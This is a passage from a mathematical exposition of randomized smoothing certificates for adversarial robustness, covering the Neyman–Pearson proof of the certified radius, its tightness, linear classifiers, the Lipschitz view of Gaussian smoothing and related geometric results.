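5. Among all functions between 0 and 1 with area p_A, find the one with the smallest weighted area. Since the weight increases with y, the area should lie as far to the left as possible. The function is 1 up to y = p_A and 0 after that.
6. Its weighted area is the probability that a normal variable with mean μ falls below Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ).

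In the running example with μ = 1, the weight is 0.17 at y = 0.1, 0.61 at y = 0.5 and 2.18 at y = 0.9. The worst function covers the first nine tenths of the interval, which hold only 61.1% of the weight.

The published version omits the factor μ in front of Φ⁻¹(y) in the weight. This error doesn't affect the proof, because step 5 requires only that the weight increase with y, and the final calculation uses the correct densities.

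Step 5 is the one-dimensional case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which is almost obvious. The reduction in the first two steps requires the noise to be the same in every direction. The general lemma does not, so it also applies to other kinds of noise, although the worst set is then usually not a half-space.

Probabilists knew both bounds two decades before anyone used them for classifiers. In *The Size of Singular Component and Shift Inequalities*, Bobkov (1999) studied how much the probability of a set can change when the distribution is shifted by δ. For a standard Gaussian and a set of probability p, he gives the bounds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖), notes that half-spaces perpendicular to the shift reach them, and cites a 1998 paper by Kuelbs and Li. He also characterised the other distributions with independent, identically distributed coordinates that obey bounds of this form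 with ‖δ‖ multiplied by a constant, which include Laplace noise. He derived the bounds by limiting the gradient of an averaged function, which is close to how Salman and colleagues proved the radius from a Lipschitz constant in 2019.

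## What tight means, and the case of linear classifiers

Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight, and the word could mean three different things:

- Nobody can prove a larger radius from σ, p_A and p_B alone.
- For a particular base classifier, the prediction of g changes just beyond R.
- For trained networks, R is close to the distance at which the prediction changes.

The 2019 tightness theorem proves only that no larger radius can be certified from σ, p_A and p_B alone. With two classes, the prediction changes just beyond R if f is a linear classifier, and essentially only then. For trained networks, researchers use attacks to estimate how close R is to the distance at which the prediction changes.

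The literature uses "tight" in more than one of these senses. Cohen and colleagues note in a footnote that their theorem and their result on linear classifiers use it differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, define the "tightest possible" radius as that of the largest ball around x that contains no adversarial example for g. This is the true radius of g at x, and R can never exceed it.

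### No larger radius from p_A and p_B

According to the theorem, for any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the given p_A and p_B at x, but its smoothed version does not return the top class at x + δ. The real network might be that classifier, so p_A and p_B alone are not enough to certify δ.

The proof constructs the classifier. As before, t is the position of a noisy image along δ, measured from x in units of σ, and μ = ‖δ‖/σ.

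1. Let region A be the half-space t ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A) and region B the half-space t ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p_B). Under noise around x, their probabilities are exactly p_A and p_B.
2. The regions do not overlap if Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≤ −Φ⁻¹(p_B), which is the same as p_A + p_B ≤ 1.
3. Let f return the top class in region A, the runner-up in region B and other classes in the gap between them.
4. Under noise around x + δ, the top class has a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ) and the runner-up Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ). The runner-up's share is larger exactly when 2μ > Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), that is, when ‖δ‖ > R.

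In the proof of the radius, the two half-spaces gave separate limits for the two classes. Here one classifier reaches both limits at once.

In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1), a perturbation of norm 0.7 gives μ = 1.4. The worst classifier returns the top class wherever t is at most 1.2816. At x + δ the top class gets only 45.3% of the votes, so the smoothed classifier no longer returns it.

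As in the proof of the radius, the worst classifier depends on the direction of δ. The theorem provides one for each direction, which is enough because a certificate based only on p_A and p_B must hold for every classifier consistent with those values. No such certificate can cover a region of any shape that contains a perturbation longer than R, so the set of provably safe perturbations is exactly a ball.

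### The premises of the theorem

Cohen and colleagues state the condition p_A + p_B ≤ 1 and call it mild. Exact shares always satisfy it, but separately estimated bounds may not. Suppose we know only that p_A is at least 0.7 and p_B is at most 0.4. The formula then gives a radius of 0.389σ, which is valid but not tight. The runner-up's share cannot exceed the remaining 0.3, so we can replace p_B by 1 − p_A = 0.3, which gives 0.524σ.

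The proof also needs enough other classes to fill the gap. The gap has probability 1 − p_A − p_B at x, and no class in it may have a share above p_B. With C classes in total, this requires

1 − p_A ≤ (C − 1)p_B.

Cohen and colleagues do not state this condition. It always holds for exact shares, since the C − 1 losing classes add up to 1 − p_A and none has more than p_B. It can fail when bounds are used instead. Suppose there are two classes and the bounds are p_A ≥ 0.6 and p_B ≤ 0.2. The formula gives a radius of 0.548σ, but with two classes p_A must be at least 0.8, which gives 0.842σ. The theorem as printed is therefore false in this case, and raising the lower bound on p_A to 1 − (C − 1)p_B fixes it. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and a lower bound of 0.9 on p_A, the problem arises only if the bound on p_B is below about 0.0001.

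If f may leave some noisy images unclassified, it needs no extra classes to fill the gap. Khilji and colleagues use this to prove tightness for classifiers that discard noisy copies. They assign two classes to opposite half-lines, and the filter rejects everything in between. The nearest decision boundary then lies at exactly R for any two shares that add up to at most 1.

### Knowing every share at x

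The formula uses only the two largest shares. Even a certifier who knew the exact share of every class at x could not prove a larger radius, because the construction can match them all by cutting the gap into slabs, one for each remaining class, each with the right probability.

In the earlier example, the four classes have shares of 0.45, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15. Let f return the top class for t up to −0.126, the third class from there to 0.385, the fourth from there to 0.842 and the runner-up beyond that, which gives each class exactly its share. The radius is 0.358σ. At that distance the top class and the runner-up tie at 31.4%, while the other two have 19.7% and 17.5%. Just beyond it, the runner-up has the largest share.

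Other kinds of information do help. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* calls the radius of Cohen and colleagues the best certificate obtainable from the prediction probability alone, then adds a further fact about f. Suppose f classifies point clouds and its output doesn't change when all the points shift together. A certificate can then subtract the average movement from the perturbation before measuring its length. This certificate is tight given the extra information, because the noise that remains after the subtraction is still Gaussian with the same σ in every direction. If f also ignores rotations, a certificate can rotate the perturbed cloud back towards the original before measuring, but this certificate is not tight. The paper derives a tight one, which can be stronger, by searching only among classifiers that share f's invariances.

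Rose and Oprea (2026) apply the same standard to attacks on training data in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They certify a prediction only if it holds for every function consistent with bounds on the two leading probabilities. Their noise is a mixture over a huge number of possible subsamples of the training set. The Neyman–Pearson construction is usually impractical for such a mixture, so they bound divergences instead.

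### Two-class linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two classes, R is the true radius. Such a classifier returns

f(x) = sign(w·x + b),

where w is a vector of weights and b a number. Its boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x to that boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. No smaller perturbation can change the prediction of f, so nobody needs smoothing to certify it.

Smoothing this classifier changes none of its predictions. For noise z, the value w·(x + z) + b is w·x + b plus the normal variable w·z, which has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The probability that the total is positive is

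Φ((w·x + b)/(σ‖w‖)).

This is above one half exactly when w·x + b is positive. So for every σ, g returns the same class as f at every point off the boundary.

The certificate then recovers the distance to the boundary. The top class has the share p_A = Φ(|w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖)), and with two classes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ, σ cancels, and

R = |w·x + b|/‖w‖.

An attacker who moves x straight towards the boundary by any distance greater than R crosses it and changes the prediction. The noise level affects the vote but not the radius. For a point 0.641 from the boundary:

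| σ | p_A | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.641 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.641 |
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.641 |

The certificate is exact only with the true p_A. Estimating p_A from 100,000 noisy copies limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, which is too small for points further from the boundary than that, as *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows for the linear case. The certified radius then also depends on σ. For a point at distance 1, σ = 0.12 can certify at most 0.46. With σ = 10, the certified radius is typically about 0.88, because the vote is nearly even and σ multiplies the sampling error.

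The result also needs two classes. A linear classifier with three classes gives each class a score that is linear in x and returns the class with the highest score, so its regions can be wedges that meet at a corner. Suppose that in two dimensions class A has a wedge of 60 degrees and the other two classes have 150 degrees each. Just inside the tip of A's wedge, f returns A, but A gets only about one sixth of the votes and the other classes get about five twelfths each, so g and f disagree.

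### Only half-spaces make the radius exact

The converse is also true for two classes when p_A is strictly between one half and 1. If the true radius at some input equals R, then f is a half-space classifier, except on a set of probability zero.

1. Since the true radius is R, there are inputs at distances only just beyond R, or at R itself, where the top class has at most half the votes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that Gaussian smoothing makes the shares infinitely differentiable, so they change continuously. Some δ of length exactly R therefore also leaves the top class with at most half.
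2. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a lower bound of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) for that share. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the bound is Φ(0), or one half. The share is therefore exactly one half, and f reaches the lower bound.
3. As the proof of the lemma showed, f can reach the bound only if it returns the top class on the half-space and nowhere else, apart from a set of probability zero.

If a two-class base classifier has a curved or broken boundary, its certified radius is therefore too small at every input. If the radius is exact at one input, f is a half-space classifier, so the radius is exact at every input. With more classes and the full formula, the same argument shows that for the radius to be exact, the top class must fill one half-space and the runner-up the opposite one, while the other classes may divide the gap between them in any way.

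### Slabs and balls

The converse does not limit how far R can fall short of the true robust radius. The gap depends on the shape of the region where f returns the top class. Each of the following regions gives p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 at x, so the certified radius is 1.28σ for all of them.

Suppose f returns the top class in a slab centred on x, where |t| ≤ 1.645, and the other class outside it. Here t is the displacement from x along one fixed direction, in units of σ. The slab contains 90% of the noisy copies of x. If x moves by μσ across the slab, the share falls to Φ(1.645 − μ) − Φ(−1.645 − μ), which reaches one half at μ = 1.64. The true radius is therefore 1.64σ, about 28% larger than the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, the true radius is 0.822 and the certified radius is 0.641.

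Suppose the base classifier returns the top class only inside a ball centred on x. In 1,000 dimensions, the length of the noise averages about 31.6σ with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ, so a ball of radius 32.5σ contains 90% of the noisy copies. To reduce that share to one half, an attacker has to increase the typical distance from x to a noisy copy by about 0.9σ. The perturbation δ is nearly perpendicular to almost every noise vector, so it adds little to that distance. In d dimensions, a shift of length μσ adds only about μ²σ/(2√d), so the attacker needs a shift of about 7.6σ, which is six times the certified radius.

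In general, μ² has to be close to 1.28√(2d), so the true radius grows roughly as 1.35σ times the fourth root of d. The certified radius does not grow at all:

| Dimensions | Example | True radius of the ball | Ratio to 1.28σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the slab | 1.64σ | 1.3 |
| 10 | | 2.6σ | 2.0 |
| 100 | | 4.4σ | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | | 7.6σ | 6.0 |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 image | 10.1σ | 7.9 |
| 150,528 | ImageNet input | 26.5σ | 21 |

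Now let f return the other class only in the thin slab |t| ≤ 0.126 around x, which contains 10% of the noisy copies. A slab of fixed width contains the most noisy copies when the noise is centred on it, so the other class gets at most 10% of the copies at any input. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the top class at every input, and the true radius is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues use a thicker version of this slab to show that the ratio of the true radius to the certified radius can be arbitrarily large. If the other class has 46% of the votes at x, the certificate is only 0.1σ, yet g returns the top class everywhere. As the slab's share at x approaches one half, the certificate shrinks to zero while the true radius stays infinite.

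None of these shapes contradicts the tightness theorem, because the formula depends only on the 90 to 10 vote at x, and a half-space classifier with the same vote has a true radius of 1.28σ.

### Perfect and noise-based certificates

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* names the two quantities in these comparisons. Both are lower bounds on the top class's share within distance ε of x.

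The perfect certificate is the lowest share that the top class of f has at any input within ε of x, so it uses full knowledge of f. The noise-based certificate uses only the shares of f at x under one or more noise distributions. It is the lowest share within ε among all base classifiers that have those same shares. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues is the special case with one distribution, the Gaussian that defines g. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* calls the difference between the perfect and the noise-based certificate the underestimation.

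At ε = 1.28σ, the noise-based certificate is 0.5 for every region with p_A = 0.9:

| Where f returns the top class | Perfect certificate | Underestimation | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.50 | 0 | 1.28σ |
| Slab centred on x | 0.64 | 0.14 | 1.64σ |
| Ball centred on x, 1,000 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.39 | 7.6σ |
| Everywhere except a thin slab | 0.90 | 0.40 | infinite |

The ball is the most informative row for image classifiers, because its gap comes from curvature and dimension together. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* proves a similar result for cones, with noise spread uniformly over a ball instead of Gaussian noise. The underestimation is larger for narrower cones, and for the narrowest it approaches 1, its largest possible value, as the dimension grows. The theorem does not carry over directly to Gaussian noise, but the cause is the same in both cases,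 since a single share at x contains no information about how the boundary bends.

Measuring the top class's share at a second noise level can reveal that a certificate is too small. If f is a half-space classifier, the share must fall as the noise grows. In the table for the linear classifier, it falls from 0.995 at σ = 0.25 to 0.739 at σ = 1. If the share rises instead, f is not a half-space classifier and the certificate is not exact. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* applies the corresponding test for uniform noise to CIFAR-10 networks. When the radius of the noise increased by 0.05, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The test does not measure by how much the certificate is too small.

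### Information that narrows the gap

The gap between the two certificates shrinks as the certifier learns more about f, and several groups have tried different kinds of information.

Mohapatra and colleagues add the gradient to the certificate, meaning the rate at which the top class's share at x changes in each direction. Among classifiers with a given p_A, only a half-space has the largest possible gradient, and its L2 radius stays at σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The radius grows most when the gradient is zero, because a half-space always has a nonzero gradient. The worst classifier is then the slab, and the certified radius rises to the slab's true radius. It rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ at p_A = 0.6, from 1.28σ to 1.64σ at 0.9, and from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at 0.99.

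The ball also has a zero gradient at its centre, so knowing the gradient raises its certificate to 1.64σ as well, far short of 7.6σ. Levine and colleagues, who derived the same kind of certificate in 2020, describe the improvement as relatively modest. They regard this as a useful negative result because their bound is tight for the share and the gradient together. Measuring the gradient also takes a lot of computation, since their estimator needs a number of samples proportional to the number of pixels.

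Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the vote shares of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier equal their Taylor series around x everywhere. A certifier who knew every derivative at x could therefore reconstruct the shares at all other inputs and certify the exact region where the top class keeps more than half the votes. Nobody can measure infinitely many derivatives, but the result shows that the gap comes from missing information and not from the smoothing.

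A certifier can also sample f with a second noise distribution, used only for certification. In the ball example, it could draw noise only from inside the ball of radius 32.5σ and find that every copy gets the top class. Since the ball accounts for the whole 90% share, f must return the other class outside it. This determines f almost everywhere, so the certifier can certify the full 7.6σ. Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that such a second distribution exists for every two-class base classifier. Choosing it, however, requires knowing the decision region, which is hard for a neural network.

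They also show that with ordinary Gaussian noise, no certification method can prove a radius that grows in proportion to √d, even if f is correct on all the noise inside such a ball. The fourth-root growth in the table is an example. Noise with more of its probability near the centre allows a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d, but in practice sampling error quickly suppresses this growth.

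*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* generalises the idea to many distributions. It covers the space around x with a grid of small squares and samples f uniformly in each one. As the squares shrink, the noise-based certificate converges to the perfect one. Without prior knowledge of the boundary, the number of squares in the proof grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes the construction impractical for images.

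Delattre and colleagues use a limit on how fast the base network's scores can change. A network with such a limit cannot jump from one class to the other at a boundary, as the half-space classifier does, so the worst case becomes a gradual slope. If the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, σ is 0.12 and the average score is 0.9, the radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.50σ, or from 0.154 to 0.180. Delattre and colleagues estimated the limit by searching for the steepest change near each image. The search can miss a steeper change, so their larger radii help explain the gap on real networks but are not guarantees.

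## The Lipschitz reading of Gaussian smoothing

The Neyman–Pearson proof compares two inputs, x and x + δ, and finds the worst-case classifier for that pair. Salman and colleagues published a second proof four months later. It bounds how steeply a class's share of the vote can change at each input, and integrating that bound along the line from x to x + δ gives the same radius. The second proof also applies directly to averaged scores.

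### Dividing a margin by a slope

A function H is L-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved:

|H(x) − H(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest L for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function, it is the steepest slope anywhere.

If the class scores are L-Lipschitz, the margin between the top two gives a certified radius. Suppose the top class scores 0.9 and the runner-up scores 0.1. At distance r, the top score is still at least 0.9 − Lr and the runner-up's is at most 0.1 + Lr, so they cannot meet before r = 0.8/(2L). In general, for top score p_A and runner-up score p_B, the certified radius is (p_A − p_B)/(2L).

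A margin gives no certified radius without a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image, and it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound on its slope, but the bound is normally so large that the certified radius is close to zero.

A base classifier that returns only a class has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary. Averaging its output over Gaussian noise removes the jump, and the noise level alone determines how steep the average can be.

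### The gradient of an average

Let h(v) be 1 if f returns a given class at the noisy image v, and 0 otherwise. The class's share of the vote at x is H(x) = E[h(x + z)]. Its gradient follows in three steps:

1. Write H(x) as an integral of h(v) times the density of N(x, σ²I) at v. The input x now appears only in the density, which is proportional to exp(−‖v − x‖²/(2σ²)).
2. Differentiating that density with respect to x multiplies it by (v − x)/σ².
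3. Since v − x is the noise z, the gradient is

∇H(x) = E[z h(x + z)]/σ².

This formula is known as Stein's lemma, after a 1981 paper by Charles Stein. It contains no derivative of h, so it holds even when h jumps between 0 and 1. The gradient is the average noise vector among the copies assigned to the class, multiplied by the class's share and divided by σ². If those copies lie evenly on all sides of x, their noise vectors cancel and the gradient is zero.

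An attacker could use the formula to estimate the gradient of the vote without looking inside the network. Salman and colleagues tried this, found the attack quite weak, and suspected that the estimate was too noisy. The high dimension of the images supports this explanation. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, a single term z/σ² has a length of about 111, while the gradient's length is at most 0.8, as the next bound shows. It takes on the order of 10,000 samples to reduce the average's error to the length of the gradient, and their attacks used at most 128.

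### One constant for every input

We bound the slope of H along any unit vector u. This slope is E[t h]/σ, where t = u·z/σ is the noise along u in units of σ and has a standard normal distribution.

The first bound of Salman and colleagues uses only the fact that |h| ≤ 1. The product t h is then at most |t|, whose average is √(2/π), so H is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.798/σ.

This bound is twice as large as it needs to be, because reaching it would require h to be −1 wherever t is negative, and votes lie between 0 and 1. With that restriction, the average of t·h is largest when h is 1 where t is positive and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 1/√(2π), half the average of |t|, which gives a constant of 0.399/σ. A half-space whose boundary passes through x reaches this constant, so it is sharp.

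Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, also prove the halved constant. They attribute the improvement to the extra assumption that the base network's scores are Lipschitz, but the argument above works without that assumption.

The larger constant, 0.798/σ, is correct for the margin between two classes, which ranges from −1 to 1. Dividing the margin by it gives the same radius as applying 0.399/σ to each class, because the two per-class constants add up to 0.798/σ. The radius is halved only if 0.798/σ is applied to each class separately.

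In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1), a Lipschitz constant of 0.798/σ for each class certifies a radius of 0.50σ, or 0.251. The sharp constant certifies 1.00σ, or 0.501, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies 1.28σ, or 0.641. Since the margin p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, even the sharp constant never certifies more than √(π/2)σ, or about 1.25σ.

For small μ this nearly matches the total variation bound. For larger μ the total variation distance grows more slowly, so the total variation bound certifies a slightly larger radius, 1.05σ in the example.

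### The steepest slope at a given share

A single Lipschitz constant ignores the size of the vote share. The half-space that reaches a slope of 0.399/σ has exactly half the vote at x, so it cannot be the real classifier if p_A is 0.9. Salman and colleagues get a sharper result by finding the steepest possible slope among all functions h with values between 0 and 1 and a given average p.

1. Let h* be 1 where t ≥ c and 0 elsewhere, with c = −Φ⁻¹(p). Its average is p, and it describes a half-space perpendicular to u.
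2. For any other h with the same average, the product (h − h*)(t − c) is never positive. Where t ≥ c, the first factor is h − 1, which is at most 0. Where t < c, the first factor is h, which is at least 0, and the second is negative.
3. Averaging the product gives E[t h] − E[t h*] ≤ c(E[h] − E[h*]) = 0, so no h has a steeper slope than h*.
4. For h* itself, E[t h*] is the integral of tφ(t) from c upwards, where φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. That integral equals φ(c), which is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) because φ is symmetric.

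Where a smoothed function has value p, its slope is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states this bound explicitly and uses it outside classification, to make forecasts stable.

The second step uses the Neyman–Pearson argument again, with t in place of the likelihood ratio. Salman and colleagues describe it as an exchange. If h differs from h*, we can move some of its weight from lower to higher values of t without changing the average, and every such move makes the slope steeper.

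At σ = 0.5, the limits are:

| Share p | Steepest possible slope |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.798 |
| 0.6 | 0.773 |
| 0.9 | 0.351 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 |

The slope is measured in vote share per unit of L2 distance, and its limit is the same at a vote share of 0.1 as at 0.9, and at 0.01 as at 0.99. A class with 99.9% of the vote can lose its share only very slowly at first, so the certified radius has no upper limit.

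### Straightening the slope with Φ⁻¹

The limit varies with p, but a change of scale makes it constant. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(H(x)) is the slope of H divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(H(x))), and the two factors of φ cancel. For every h with values between 0 and 1, and every pair of inputs,

|Φ⁻¹(H(x)) − Φ⁻¹(H(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖/σ.

So Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed value H is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, unless h equals 0 almost everywhere or 1 almost everywhere. In those cases H is constant and Φ⁻¹(H) is infinite. Salman and colleagues prove the result for σ = 1, and Cohen and colleagues quote it for general σ in a later version of their paper.

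The certified radius is now a margin divided by a bound on the slope. With two classes, the prediction stays the same as long as the top class's share H is above one half, or equivalently Φ⁻¹(H) is above 0. In the running example, Φ⁻¹(H) starts at 1.2816 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it stays positive up to a distance of 1.2816/2 ≈ 0.641.

With more classes, Φ⁻¹ of the top class's share falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ while Φ⁻¹ of any rival's share rises by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. The top class therefore stays ahead until

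‖δ‖ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues. No step compares two probability distributions, and none mentions a statistical test.

The Lipschitz form also implies that moving the input by some distance changes the certified radius by at most that distance, because the gap changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance and the radius is σ/2 times the gap. If the radius is 0.641 at one image, it is at least 0.541 at every image within 0.1 of it. This matters because a deployed system has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the system certifies a radius of 0.641 for that image and the attacker moved it by less than 0.641, the original image had the same prediction.

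Brau and colleagues explain certificates like this one geometrically. The largest valid certificate is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and the gradient of that distance has norm 1 almost everywhere. Any 1-Lipschitz function that equals zero on the boundary never exceeds this distance. With two classes, σΦ⁻¹(H(x)) is such a function for the smoothed classifier, and it equals the distance only if f is a half-space classifier.

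### Why a local bound loses nothing

A limit on slopes normally gives a weaker result than a direct comparison of two points. The function with the steepest slope at x may not be the steepest a little further on, and in that case no single function can change by as much as the worst-case slopes add up to.

The constant 0.399/σ gives a loose certificate in this way. The smoothed classifier has this slope at a given point only if the base classifier is a half-space whose boundary passes through that point. No single base classifier can keep that slope as the input moves, because its boundary would have to move too.

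A single classifier attains the level-dependent bound at every point on the path from x to x + δ. It is the half-space with boundary perpendicular to δ that contains 90% of the noisy copies of x. After a step along δ, it contains a smaller share of the noisy copies, but it still has the steepest slope of any function with that share. Starting at p_A and integrating this slope along the path gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ), the lower bound from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

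The table follows the running example:

| Distance from x | Steepest slope at that share | Share at least | Share at least, with the single constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.351 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.783 | 0.701 |
| 0.5 | 0.767 | 0.611 | 0.501 |
| 0.641 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 0.389 |

The single-constant bound uses a slope of 0.798 throughout. In the real worst case, the slope starts at less than half of that and reaches 0.798 only at the decision boundary. The two bounds nearly agree when the shares start near one half. Salman and colleagues remark that their two bounds give the same radius for small margins, but this holds only with the halved constant and with both shares close to one half.

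### Averaged scores

The proof only requires h to lie between 0 and 1, so h can be either a vote or a network's score for a class, and the radius formula also holds for soft smoothing.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues already contains part of this, because it allows f to be random. If a random classifier returns "cat" at each noisy image with probability equal to the network's score for "cat", then the share of the vote for "cat" is the average of that score. This works only if the scores add up to 1, as they do for a classifier.

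In their 2019 work on saliency maps, Levine and colleagues needed scores that do not. Each pixel has its own importance between 0 and 1, and many pixels can be important at once. They proved that if one smoothed score at x is at least as large as another after a reduction,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(H_i(x)) − 2r/σ) ≥ H_j(x),

then score i stays at least as large as score j everywhere within distance r. Solving for r gives the usual radius. Their proof extends the argument of Cohen and colleagues and does not use slopes.

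They used this to certify which pixels stay among the K most important. To guarantee that 8 of the top 10 remain, it is enough to compare the pixels ranked 8th and 12th. If fewer than 8 remained, at least three pixels would have entered from outside the top 10, including at least one originally ranked 12th or lower. At least one of the original top 8 would also have dropped out, so a pixel ranked 12th or lower would have overtaken it.

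On ImageNet, this gave useless guarantees for ordinary saliency maps. One cause was the statistical error from sampling, which was 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the usual 50 noisy copies and 150,528 values to estimate. Reducing it to 0.031 took 8,192 copies. Even then the guarantees were poor until Levine and colleagues set the highest values in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0, which turned the scores back into votes. A version that only capped the top 1% of values at 1 and zeroed the low ones worked almost as well. This suggests that a few very large values had pushed the others towards zero, where their averages were too close together to rank with certainty.

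Averaging also discards information that a certificate could use. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) gives the example of a network whose score is 0.55 on every noisy copy. Gaussian noise can reach every image, so the score is 0.55 everywhere and no perturbation can change the average. The formula still certifies only 0.126σ, because it uses only the average, and a classifier that scores 1 on a half-space containing 55% of the copies and 0 elsewhere has the same average.

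The remedy is to record how the scores are distributed. For each threshold, the share of noisy copies that score above it can be treated as a vote share, so the Neyman–Pearson bound applies to it. The average score is the area under the curve of these shares across thresholds, so integrating their lower bounds gives a lower bound on the average.

The earlier network scores "cat" at 0.6 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the rest, so its average score at a scaled shift of μ is at least 0.1 + 0.5Φ(1.2816 − μ). This stays above one half until μ = 0.44, so at σ = 0.5 the radius rises from 0.063 to 0.220. That is less than the 0.641 from counting votes, but a vote certificate covers only the class, because a majority vote gives a copy with 51% confidence the same weight as one with 99%. Kumar and colleagues want to guarantee the confidence too.

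Averaging can certify more than voting when it reduces sampling error. Delattre et al. (2023) try several ways of turning the network's raw outputs into scores, from votes to very even averages, and pick the one with the largest estimated radius for each image. They then certify the radius for that choice with fresh noise. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, this raised certified accuracy from 51.6% with votes to 53.9%, without retraining.

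The function h does not have to come from a classifier. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) protects image encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a language model to use. Its h is the cosine similarity between the encodings of a noisy copy and the clean image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, a cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the average of h is 0.9 at σ = 0.5, the cosine similarity between the smoothed encoding and the clean one stays at 0.5 or more within a distance of 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), or about 0.30.

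### Half-spaces and isoperimetry

The function φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) has a much older role in geometry. The isoperimetric problem asks which shape has the smallest boundary for a given volume. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces volume, and the size of a boundary is the rate at which the shape's probability grows when it expands by a small distance in every direction. The answer is a half-space, and for σ = 1 a half-space of probability p has a boundary of size φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). According to Bouyrie (2017), in *Rigidity phenomenons for an infinite dimension diffusion operator*, Borell proved that half-spaces have the smallest boundary in the mid-1970s, and Sudakov and Tsirelson did so independently.

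The same half-space therefore has both the smallest boundary and the steepest slope. When the Gaussian cloud moves in one direction, it gains probability across the parts of the boundary that face one way and loses it across the parts that face the other. All of a half-space's boundary faces the same way, so these changes do not cancel. The slab centred on x that contains 90% of the cloud has a larger boundary, 0.206 compared with 0.175 for the half-space, but its two faces point in opposite directions, so the gain and the loss cancel and the slope is zero.

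The Lipschitz property also predates smoothing. In 1996 Bakry and Ledoux extended the Gaussian theorem to a wide class of spaces and proved an inequality in the reverse direction. Bouyrie explains that this reverse inequality means that Φ⁻¹ of an averaged function is Lipschitz. The averaging is done by the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck semigroup, which shrinks the input by a factor and then adds Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian smoothing up to a change of scale. Salman and colleagues cite none of this work and prove the lemma from scratch in about half a page.

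### Two ways to a known slope

A separate field builds networks with a small Lipschitz constant by restricting the weights so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and then trains them for large margins. Brau and colleagues reviewed ten years of this work in 2026. In a section titled "Randomized Smoothing is Lipschitz", they describe smoothing as the same kind of constraint, imposed by averaging instead of by the architecture. They recover the radius of Cohen and colleagues by putting Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed shares into their margin formula.

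The main practical difference is how much computation a certificate takes. A network with a known Lipschitz constant can certify an image in a single run, without sampling error. In one CIFAR-10 comparison by Delattre and colleagues in 2023, certifying an image took 0.004 seconds using the network's own constant and 0.9 seconds using smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies. The two approaches can also be combined, since a base network that itself has a small Lipschitz constant allows a larger certified radius.

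In return, smoothing works with networks that have no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that attention, the central operation in transformers, is not Lipschitz because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. They know of no transformer certified by design at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. With smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of the vote has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any f. In 2023, Delattre and colleagues used smoothing to certify an ImageNet classifier made of a denoising network followed by a vision transformer. It reached 69.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and took about seven seconds per image.

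## How exact privacy accounting recovers the same radius

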